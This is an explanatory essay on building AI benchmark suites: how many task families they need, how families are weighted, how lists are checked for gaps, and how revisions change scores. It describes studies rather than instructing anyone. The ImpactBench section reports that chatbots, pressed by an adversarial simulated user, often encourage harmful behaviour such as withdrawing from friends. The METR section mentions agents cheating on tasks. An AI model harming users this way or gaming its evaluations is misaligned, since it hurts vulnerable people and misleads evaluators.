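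Diagnosing a model's weaknesses requires dozens of families, because a developer who learns that a model is weak at mathematics still doesn't know what to repair. The subdivisions of DeepMind's ten faculties are more useful here than the faculties themselves. False alarms do fairly little harm, provided that the developer checks a suspected weakness with new items before spending money on training.

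Deployment in one profession can require hundreds of task families. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system on the important workflows of the place where it will be used, and say that tests of general abilities are no substitute. A travel agency would want separate results for cancelled flights, children travelling alone, group bookings and visa advice, because it could automate some of these and leave the others to staff. It also needs the system to be highly reliable. If the system handles 20 visa questions without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). To show that the rate is below 1%, the agency would need about 300 successes in a row.

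The total work depends on the number of families, the margin of error for each, and the time per item. The table assumes an average score of 80%, seven hours to write an item, and one hour to grade an answer. These times are rough guesses based on figures for GDPval.

| Purpose | Families | Margin for each | Items | Hours of writing | Hours of grading per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 8 | 5 points | 2,000 | 14,000 | 2,000 |
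| Diagnosis | 40 | 10 points | 2,500 | 17,000 | 2,500 |
| One profession | 300 | 10 points | 18,600 | 130,000 | 18,600 |

The last row amounts to about 70 years of full-time writing, and the grading has to be repeated for every new system. Short questions that a script can mark take far less work, which is why fine divisions are common in mathematics and rare in office work. Even MedHELM has far fewer benchmarks than tasks on its list. Running the system can also be expensive. At the $20 per attempt that OpenAI estimated for GPT-6 Astra on LifeVal, one pass through 18,600 items would cost about $370,000. For tests of AI research, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) warns that the computing required makes realistic experiments expensive at some scales and impractical at others.

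One suite can serve the first two purposes if its designers label every item at the finest level they might need. The 2,500 items for diagnosis would also give eight broad scores with margins of about 4.5 points. But dividing them among 300 duties would leave about eight items per duty, with a margin of almost 30 points. The travel agency would therefore have to write new tests for the duties where a mistake is expensive and accept pooled estimates for the rest.

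## How families are weighted and combined

A suite with forty families produces forty scores, but someone choosing between two travel assistants usually wants one result. Combining the scores means weighting them, and every list of families implies a set of weights, even if its designer never thought about them.

### The weights hidden in a list

Suppose system A scores 90 on reasoning, 90 on mathematics and 40 on social tasks, such as calming an angry customer, while system B scores 70 on each. On a plain average, A leads by 73.3 to 70. If the designer then merges reasoning and mathematics into one family because they are similar, A's scores are 90 and 40, which average 65, and B leads with 70. The merger raises the social tasks' share of the total from a third to a half, even though nobody has decided that they matter more.

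If *w* is the weight of social tasks, A's total is 90 − 50*w* and B's is always 70, so A leads whenever *w* is below 40%. Splitting social tasks into negotiating, comforting and teaching would raise *w* to 60% and lower A's total to 60. A reader who knows the 40% threshold can decide which system is better for a given purpose, which they could not do from either total.

Averaging over test items instead of families weights each family by its number of items. With 500 reasoning questions, 400 mathematics questions and 100 social tasks, A would score 85.

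A test's influence on the ranking also depends on how widely its scores are spread. Suppose two tests count equally, and two systems score 94 and 90 on the easy test but 10 and 30 on the hard one. Their averages are 52 and 60, so the hard test determines the order. As a test approaches saturation, it has less influence on the ranking even though its assigned weight stays the same.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

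Artificial Analysis released version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking of language models, in October 2026. The index is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories, with each category making up 25% of the total.

| Category | Evaluation | What the model works on | Tasks or questions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | business projects that run over several weeks | 91 | 15% |
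| | AutomationBench-AA | office routines across simulated business apps | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to real open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | technical jobs on a command line | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | research tasks on a command line | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | physics problems | 40 | 10% |
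| General | AA-Omniscience | factual questions, with credit for not inventing answers | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | very hard exam questions | 1,000 | 10% |

Although the categories are weighted equally, individual items in them count for very different amounts. One physics problem in CritPt is worth 0.25 points on the index, 25 times as much as one question in HLE-Diamond. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the new version, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57. Reliably solving four more CritPt problems would have raised a model's score by about one point, the size of that lead.

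The formula that converts a benchmark's results into a score can also act as a weight. AA-Briefcase, which has an official weight of 15% in the index, produces an Elo rating. Artificial Analysis converts this rating into a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a gain of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would have doubled the effect of each rating point without changing the official weight.

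The tasks are less varied than their category names suggest. In AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and both Terminal-Bench tests, the model works by running commands on a computer. These four tests make up 55% of the index and span three categories, so a model that uses the command line poorly loses marks in all three.

The company has also changed the weights. Its category for agents had a weight of 25% in January 2026 and 34% in June, when the company wanted to emphasise agentic tasks. By October the category was back at 25% under the name "knowledge work", although agentic tests had spread to the other categories. From version 4.3 to version 5, the best model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, links the wider gap to the replacement of public questions with private ones and the greater weight on agentic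 work. The two figures come from different scales, so the increase does not by itself show that open models suddenly fell behind.

A large lead on the index is good evidence that a model is better at this mix of office work, programming, science and factual questions. Because scores on such tests tend to rise together, the model is probably also better at similar tasks that the index leaves out. But it may still do worse on some components. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32 on the index, compared with 50 for Gemini 4 Argon, but it scored higher on FrontierCode, with 28% against 25.7%.

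The index supports much weaker conclusions about general ability. It consists mainly of English text, although some components include images for models that can read them. Artificial Analysis reports results for images, speech and other languages separately. None of the nine evaluations involves a conversation partner, because the company dropped its customer-service test in September. The index also doesn't test memory from one day to the next, because AA-Briefcase runs each task of a project separately, without the model's own earlier work. Social tasks, on which system A did so badly, have practically no weight. The total mixes success rates with a converted rating, so a score of 58 doesn't mean that a model can do 58% of any set of tasks.

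Artificial Analysis publishes separate indices for professional use in healthcare, engineering and economics, each with its own mix of tests, so a hospital should look at the healthcare index before the general one.

### Four rules and what they assume about generality

The same scores for A and B give different results under the main rules in use. The second row assumes a company whose staff spend 20% of their time on reasoning tasks, 10% on mathematics and 70% on dealing with people.

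| Rule | System A | System B | What it takes generality to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 73.3 | 70 | a good average over the listed families |
| Weights by hours | 55 | 70 | doing a large share of what people do |
| Lowest score | 40 | 70 | having no serious gap |
| Profile without a total | 90, 90, 40 | 70, 70, 70 | several abilities that have no common unit |

*Equal weights* are the usual choice when nobody knows which families matter most, as with the ten components of "A Definition of AGI". They are simple to explain and hard to manipulate after the results are in. But they treat every family as an equally important part of ability, and a high score in one family can offset a low score in any other. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates each benchmark's influence from the pattern of scores instead of setting weights by hand.

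*Weights by money or hours* have the advantage over equal weights that splitting a family doesn't change its total weight. If social tasks take up 70% of working time, dividing them into three families divides the 70% as well. Merging reasoning with mathematics also makes no difference, provided the evaluator weights the two by hours within the new family. However, the result describes only one economy or one employer, and it reflects all the biases of the records used to set the weights. GDPval uses wages only to choose occupations, so even its average isn't weighted by money.

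*The lowest score* suits work in which one failure spoils everything. It is also the strictest way to treat generality, because a high score in mathematics can't make up for a low score in dealing with people. Several components of the Artificial Analysis index apply this rule within a task. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit if the model does something it was supposed to avoid, even if it completes every objective. GDP.pdf counts an answer only if it meets all of the task's criteria, and there are about 13 per task. A model that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 51% of the tasks.

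The lowest score across families is very sensitive to chance. Suppose a system has a true success rate of 80% in each of fifty families, and each family has 20 items. The lowest of the fifty scores will be about 58% on average, even though the system has no weak family. Dividing the items into more families makes this worse, so a rule based on the lowest score needs a short list of essential families with many items in each.

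*A profile* leaves the weighting to the reader. It can still support a ranking when one system scores higher in every family, because that system comes out ahead under any weights. If each system leads in some families, as A and B do, the order depends on what the reader needs. The drawback is that readers eventually have to choose, and someone faced with forty numbers may weight them more carelessly than the designer would have.

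### Benchmarks as elections

A designer who worries that tests use different scales might combine the models' rankings on each task instead of their scores. Each task is then like a voter ranking candidates. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) calls such suites ordinal, and suites that average scores cardinal. HELM was ordinal and ranked models by *win rate*, the share of its comparisons with other models that a model wins across all tasks.

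In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system based on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. In Zhang and Hardt's version for benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models, no ordinal rule can satisfy all of these:

- *No dictator*: no single task determines the overall order regardless of the rest.
- *Pareto efficiency*: a model that ranks above another on every task also ranks above it overall.
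- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
- *Universality*: the rule works for any combination of rankings.

Zhang and Hardt show with nine tasks that win rates violate the independence condition. Adding model S to a leaderboard that already includes models P, Q and R can change the order of those three.

| Tasks | Order before | Order after |
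|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Before S is added, P and Q are tied with ten wins each, and R has seven. Q beats S on all nine tasks and P beats it on six, so Q now leads with 19 wins to 16. The order of P and Q is the same on every task as before, and the tie broke only because someone tested another model that isn't a contender for first place.

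Majority comparisons avoid this problem. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that if the evaluator counts the tasks on which one model does at least as well as another, adding more models can't change the result for that pair. But in the example, P beats Q on six tasks, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five. These majorities form a cycle, so they don't give a ranking.

When the voters are people, a single ranking can also fail a large minority. Suppose 60% of users prefer models *a*, *b* and *c*, while the other 40% strongly prefer *d*. If the leaderboard puts *a*, *b* and *c* on top and people try only the top three, that 40% never find the model they would like best. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) draws on voting theory for ways to fairly represent every large group with similar preferences.

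### Why diverse suites have less stable rankings

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, and it doesn't show how large the problem is in practice, so Zhang and Hardt measured two properties of existing suites. *Diversity* is how much the models' ranking differs from task to task, from 0 if the rankings are identical to 1 if they look random. *Sensitivity* is how much the overall ranking can shift after changes that don't affect the ranking on any single task.

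For suites that average scores, the change was to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This pulls all the models' scores towards chance without, on average, changing their order. On a yes-or-no task with half the answers randomised, scores of 90 and 50 become 70 and 50. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 20, which affects the ranking in the same way as halving the task's weight. In the two-family version of the earlier example, randomising half the answers on the social tasks would cut their effective weight from a half to a third and put A back in the lead.

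A program then searched for the combination of changes that would disturb the ranking most. It could reduce a task's influence to about a hundredth of its original value, sometimes less. The results for three suites show the range.

| Suite | Models | Diversity | Pairs of models reversed | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 9 places |
| GLUE | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 62 places |
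| OpenLLM | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 85 places |

Hugging Face's OpenLLM leaderboard at the time combined six tests of common sense, mathematics, science and other subjects. Across seven suites of this type, Zhang and Hardt found a correlation between diversity and sensitivity of 0.96 when they measured sensitivity by the pairs of models that switched order, and 0.77 when they measured it by the largest change in a model's rank.

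For ordinal suites, Zhang and Hardt first ranked only the top 20% of models, then used a program to choose which weaker models to add. In more than half of the 11 suites, adding these models moved at least one leading model by at least half the length of the ranking. The correlations with diversity were lower, at 0.61 and 0.50, perhaps because the researchers had to fill in missing scores.

These are worst cases, found by a program that searched for disruptive changes, so an ordinary revision would disturb a ranking less. But OpenLLM's ranking was fragile even under mild changes. When the program had to keep at least half the correct answers in every task, it could still move one model by 45% of the ranking's length. OpenLLM's high diversity may also overstate how different its tasks are. Almost anyone could submit a model, and Zhang and Hardt suspect that unreliable entries contributed to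 the disagreement between tasks.

The lower stability of broad suites is no reason to build narrow ones. Copying one task a hundred times would produce a perfectly stable ranking but wouldn't measure performance on other tasks. A broad suite is less stable because its tasks genuinely rank systems differently, so the overall order depends on the weights. Someone who has good reasons for particular weights needn't worry that other weights would give another order, but the instability is a serious problem for a plain average, whose designer usually has no such reasons.

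### What survived reweighting in ImpactBench

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), a team led from the MIT Media Lab, checked their own results for this problem. Their *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* tested how chatbots' behaviour might affect people's wellbeing, using 809 criteria drawn from 26 benchmarks. Of the criteria, 460 describe helpful behaviour, such as encouraging students to reason for themselves, and 349 describe harmful behaviour, such as encouraging someone to withdraw from friends.

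Each criterion had three scenarios, each with a version for a teenager and one for an adult. A language model played the user for up to six turns and tried to make the chatbot fail, and another model judged the conversation. Testing ten chatbots this way produced 48,540 conversations. The chatbots showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%.

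These figures give every conversation the same weight, so benchmarks with more criteria count for more. Two of them, KORA and the Stanford Taxonomy, supply 183 of the 349 harm criteria and so make up 52% of the harm score. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues recalculated the results with equal weight for each benchmark, which reduces those two benchmarks' combined share to 8%. The table shows how often the top seven models avoided harm.

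| Model | Equal weight per conversation | Equal weight per benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% (5th) | 55.9% (5th) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 50.5% (6th) | 47.1% (7th) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 49.9% (7th) | 48.0% (6th) |

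Weighting benchmarks equally also favors some harm criteria over others. Two of the benchmarks have only one harm criterion each, so each of those criteria counts 109 times as much as any one of the 109 in the Stanford Taxonomy.

Several conclusions held under both schemes. Terra was best at avoiding harm and DeepSeek V4 Flash was worst. All ten models did better on the helpful criteria than on the harm criteria, and they differed much more on the harm criteria. Terra's advantage over Luna in avoiding harm remained when the researchers left out any one benchmark. Its lead over Luna in helpfulness was only 0.2 points, and leaving out either KORA or the Stanford Taxonomy reversed it, so the two models are best treated as equal on that measure.

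Reweighting can't correct an error that affects all the benchmarks. The judge was Luna, one of the ten models under test and closely related to Terra, so a bias towards itself and related models could raise both models' scores under any weights. The majority of human experts agreed with the judge in 83% of the cases they reviewed, which makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule out a small one. The higher scores for helpfulness don't prove that avoiding harm is harder, because the two sets of criteria test different behaviour.

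Archiwaranguprok and colleagues recommend reading each model's results as a profile. GLM-5.2, for example, came ninth of ten in overall helpfulness but first on the benchmark for supporting creative work. Their public website lets people look up the areas they care about and, they say, does not impose a single weighting. Yet the site's "nutrition label" for each model begins with an overall grade. Luna gets a B− for a score of 0.71, and Claude Sonnet 5 gets a C+ for 0.69. These scores match the averages over all conversations. If every benchmark counted equally, and helpfulness counted as much as avoiding harm, both models would score 0.654.

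## How a list is checked for gaps and revised

No set of weights can make up for a task family that the list leaves out. If a travel company tests its assistant only on bookings, refunds and visa advice, it won't learn how well the assistant helps passengers when a strike cancels every train, however carefully it weights those three families. Designers look for such gaps by asking experts to compare the list with the range of tasks it should cover, testing whether its scores predict performance on other tasks, and checking failures in real use against the list.

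### Three checks

Experts can check *content validity*, the degree to which the test items represent the whole intended range, by comparing the items with a written description of that range. For a travel agency's desk, the description might list every duty over a year, including the rare ones. The experts then mark which duties have no test items and which items match no duty. MedHELM's doctors did something similar when their comments enlarged the draft list by almost a quarter. The check takes fairly little work, but experts may overlook things they do without effort, such as reading a departure board in a photograph.

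The second check tests how well the list supports prediction, which Burden considers a core part of evaluation. An evaluator leaves out one family, predicts each system's score on it from the other families, and compares the prediction with the real score. Suppose the predictions for ten assistants are within 4 points on group bookings but off by an average of 25 points on refunds. Refunds then require something that the rest of the list doesn't measure, and related tasks missing from the list, such as insurance claims, probably deserve tests too. Zhou and colleagues did this on a larger scale when they used demand ratings to predict success on whole benchmarks.

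A list that passes this test may still predict real use badly because, as Prunty and colleagues point out, a deployed system will very probably meet untested combinations of demands. The third check therefore starts from failures in use. Suppose a company collects 200 errands that its assistant got wrong and assigns each to a family on the list. If 120 belong to families with low scores, the scores correctly indicated a weakness there. If 50 belong to families with high scores, the items in those families are too easy or too unlike real requests, and the company should write better ones. If the remaining 30 fit no family, the list needs a new one. This check finds only failures that somebody notices and reports. A traveller may discover only at the border that the assistant's visa advice was wrong, and may never tell the company.

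### Common faults in 445 benchmarks

Many designers skip part of this work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522, and 29 experts excluded another 77 by hand.

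The experts recorded how each benchmark gets from an abstract *phenomenon* to a *task*, a *metric* and a *claim*. For example, GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is to solve school word problems, and its metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. Construct validity depends on every step, and Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in at least one step in almost every paper.

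| Step | What the review found |
|---|---|
| Defining the phenomenon | 22% gave no definition; 48% of the definitions given were contested |
| Choosing the task | fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks |
| Selecting the items | 12% used only data that were easy to get, and another 27% did so in part |
| Comparing scores | 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
| Supporting the claim | 53% gave evidence of construct validity |

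These figures show how common it is to select tasks for convenience, a practice Raji and colleagues criticised in 2021. It can distort a score in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score therefore doesn't show how well it handles larger numbers.

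The percentages are approximate, because agreement between two experts reading the same paper averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The papers date from 2024 or earlier, before most of today's tests of agents. A bigger limitation for someone designing a list is that the review assesses benchmarks one at a time, so it would not reveal that a suite of forty sound benchmarks has no test of refunds.

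### Starting from models' errors

Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam by looking for simple tasks that models get wrong. They collected widely shared X and Reddit posts showing a new model failing at something elementary, and added public lists of failures and simple reasoning exams to make a pilot set of 500 questions. Broad headings such as "visual perception" turned out to mix several skills, so they divided the questions into 23 narrower categories, including counting objects, identifying colours and following an arrow.

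They then wrote new questions for each category. At least one of five leading models had to fail each question at least once in four tries. Each question also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a model to fail. They wrote several variants of each question, changing details such as names or layout, and dropped any question that fewer than three of four people solved. A further check for ambiguity left 136 questions, each in four versions, for a total of 544.

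The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But when a model had to answer all four versions in a set correctly four times each, those five succeeded on only 85.8% of the sets on average. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions, some of which a model gets wrong every time.

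A model that failed one version of a question was only slightly more likely to fail the other three, but different models tended to fail the same version. In one set about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. The category "spatial reasoning" doesn't capture what makes that version hard. Partly hidden objects are one recurring cause of such errors, so a designer might need a separate family for them.

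Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. This is partly because 58% of the questions include an image, but the error rate on those questions was also at least about twice the rate on text-only questions. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of sets on which it was reliable from 55% to 98% for mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% for vision.

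These gaps would be hard to find by asking people what is difficult. Across 19 categories, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and found it easy to count objects and read text in images.

The results don't show how often models fail at simple tasks in daily use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that trip models up. They don't show that people are more reliable either. On the questions that survived filtering, people answered correctly 90.8% of the time, below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody tested people on repeated tries or variants. The search also has gaps. Errors that people share online tend to be funny or absurd, so it can miss duller ones, such as a slightly wrong tax deduction. Filtering removed every question from three of the 23 categories, including calculations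 with dates and times, which a travel assistant needs constantly.

### Letting a model propose the tasks

People can write only so many new tasks, so some researchers have automated the search. EvalTree and its successors look for weaknesses among questions that already exist. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, instead have one model, the "scientist", invent task families for another, the "subject". The procedure is a loop:

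1. The scientist sees a random sample of the tasks found so far, starting with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
2. It proposes a new task family as a short program that contains the instances, the instructions and a scoring rule. It tries the tasks on the subject and adjusts their difficulty.
3. A filter finds the most similar existing tasks, and the scientist discards the proposal if it isn't interestingly different from them.
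4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. The program records a capability if it succeeds consistently and a weakness if it fails consistently.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters, from puzzles and programming to legal texts, at about 10 cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out a sequence of three arithmetic operations. People judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly agreed with human ones (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), though they were slightly too high and less accurate on very difficult tasks.

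The main weakness is that the scientist may not think of tasks it doesn't understand, and may misjudge those it does propose. One of the successes that Lu and colleagues present illustrates the second problem. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from three views. Read literally, the front view makes the object 7 units tall and the side view 5, so no such object exists. GPT-4o described a pyramid anyway, and its answer counted as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

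After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of new proposals still passed the filter, so the search was still finding new tasks. Repeated runs also produced similar collections, which Lu and colleagues interpret as a stable "signature" of the model's capabilities. But the collections would also be similar if the model habitually proposed the same kinds of task. Every task also had to fit into a short text program, so the search couldn't have found the visual errors in Humanity's First Exam.

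Using scientists from different companies should help find gaps, and the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many families they all missed. Suppose one scientist finds 100 families, another finds 80, and 60 are on both lists. The second scientist found 60% of the first one's families, so if the two searched independently, the second list should contain about 60% of all the families there are. The total would then be about 133, of which the two have found 120. But if the scientists are models with similar training data, they probably overlook the same things, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate of what is missing too low.

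Kelly and colleagues cite JaggedBench (2026), a later automated search for weaknesses, as one of several studies that mostly vary difficult problems such as competition mathematics. Such variations can show that a known ability is fragile, but they are less suited to finding a kind of task that nobody has listed.

### Testing how systems learn unfamiliar tasks

François Chollet, who introduced the ARC puzzles in 2019, would avoid the problem by testing how efficiently a system learns new tasks instead of testing a list of skills. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) calls generalisation to novel tasks the essence of intelligence and contrasts it with "skill at tasks that can be prepared for in advance". Developers can train for every task on a known list, so a high score may show only that they prepared well, and a longer list only gives them more to prepare for. A better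 test would present tasks that the system can't have seen and require only basic knowledge that everyone has. If a system could learn any task efficiently from that knowledge, gaps in a list would matter much less.

The third version of the puzzles, ARC-AGI-3, applies this argument to agents. It has 135 game-like environments, according to the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan its moves. Its score depends on how few actions it needs. People can solve every environment. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the format changed partly because the earlier versions were vulnerable to training data that targets the benchmark.

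In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in a second setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. In the second, the provider's own software preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. The table combines figures from ARC Prize and Faisal.

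| Model | Standard setup | With the provider's software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The setup can change both the scores and the order of the models, so a buyer will learn more from the setup closer to how they will use the system. In both setups, the best models have gone from scoring almost nothing to playing at a human level in about half a year, and in the second, the test no longer distinguishes between them.

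### Are the puzzles one family?

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-3 as "a benchmark of 2D puzzle games", which sounds like a single task family. The environments share a format, contain no conversation and need no knowledge of the world. Developers can prepare for that format even though they can't prepare for the rules of a hidden game. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes a contest system built on an open model that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Its agents test guesses about the rules with short series of moves, and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The system doesn't train on the test games, but Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices made for these contests.

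The opposing argument is that each game has different rules, and that exploring, inferring goals and planning are useful far beyond games. An assistant using an unfamiliar airline website needs all three. But for some models, skill carries over poorly even from one kind of ARC puzzle to another. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the second version of ARC, which uses static puzzles, and 5.81% on the third, which is interactive. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.55% on the same two versions. A model's ability to complete unfamiliar patterns is therefore poor evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar game.

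ARC-AGI-3 is best treated as one family, and a valuable one, until someone shows that its scores predict how fast agents learn things like new booking software. Chollet is right that a list of known tasks can't measure adaptability, but a test of adaptability still has to sample from many kinds of new task. The ARC series is itself becoming a list of such kinds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presents the move to interactive puzzles as a way to test exploration, memory and other abilities that static puzzles did not require. Faisal reports that a fourth version, planned for early 2027, will test the invention of new ideas. No test of adaptability can replace a list of known tasks for a company that needs correct visa advice today, since an assistant can't work out a country's entry rules by being quick to learn.

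### What a revision costs

Every revision to a list also changes what its scores mean. For example, METR measures the time horizon of AI agents, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. In January 2026, it enlarged its pool from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15, and corrected the description or human completion time of 53 others. The removed tasks were mostly dropped because they were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares how quickly the horizon of the best models doubled under the old and new pools.

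| Period | Old pool | New pool |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old results for the three earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

With a doubling time of 109 days, the horizon grows about 10-fold in a year, compared with about 17-fold for 89 days. Someone forecasting when agents will manage month-long projects would get noticeably different dates from the two pools.

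The trend became steeper because the estimates for older models fell while those for newer ones rose. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 under the old pool, and 59 times as long under the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and calls this a natural result of updating the pool without rigid selection criteria. METR also switched testing software, which had a relatively small effect. The two trends use somewhat different sets of models as well, so the new tasks may not explain the whole change.

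The revision was still worthwhile. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of them. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the uncertainty range fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months up to February, already describes the enlarged pool as nearly saturated.

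### Keeping old and new scores comparable

One way to compare scores across versions of a list is to keep some items unchanged. Suppose last year's travel assistant scored 70% on last year's list, and its successor scores 66% on this year's. If the two lists share 400 errands, on which the old assistant scored 70% and the new one scores 80%, then the new assistant is better despite its lower overall score, and the added errands are harder. METR's task pools overlap in this way, with 102 tasks left unchanged. The comparison fails if the shared items have leaked into training data, because the new assistant may then have memorised the answers. The designer should therefore keep these items private and replace a few at a time. Shared items also become useless for comparison once every system passes them.

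A second option is to run old systems on the new list, which allows a direct comparison without relying on shared items. However, companies withdraw old models. METR rescored only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available and others would have needed substantial changes to the software that runs them. Google replaced Gemini 3.5 Flash before Kelly and colleagues could include it in their main results, although they had used it to choose questions. Rescoring can also be expensive. A single run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup cost about $26,000, so rescoring ten such models would cost about $260,000.

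The third option is to give each list a version number, freeze it, and report scores only with that number. ARC Prize, for example, shows results for its three versions in separate columns. Versioning is transparent and takes little work, but by itself it interrupts every long-term trend, and readers may compare scores across versions anyway. METR avoids the interruption in its estimate for the period since 2019 by combining old results for the earliest models with new results for the rest. This assumes that the earliest models would have scored about the same on the new pool, although two versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57% of their estimated horizons when METR rescored them.

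The three options work best together. A travel company could freeze its 2026 list, keep a private set of errands in the 2027 edition, and test every assistant still available at the changeover on both editions. It should also write down the rule for choosing new errands before it sees any results, such as drawing them at random from last year's requests in each family. Otherwise, it can't tell whether next year's scores changed because the assistants improved or because someone chose different errands.
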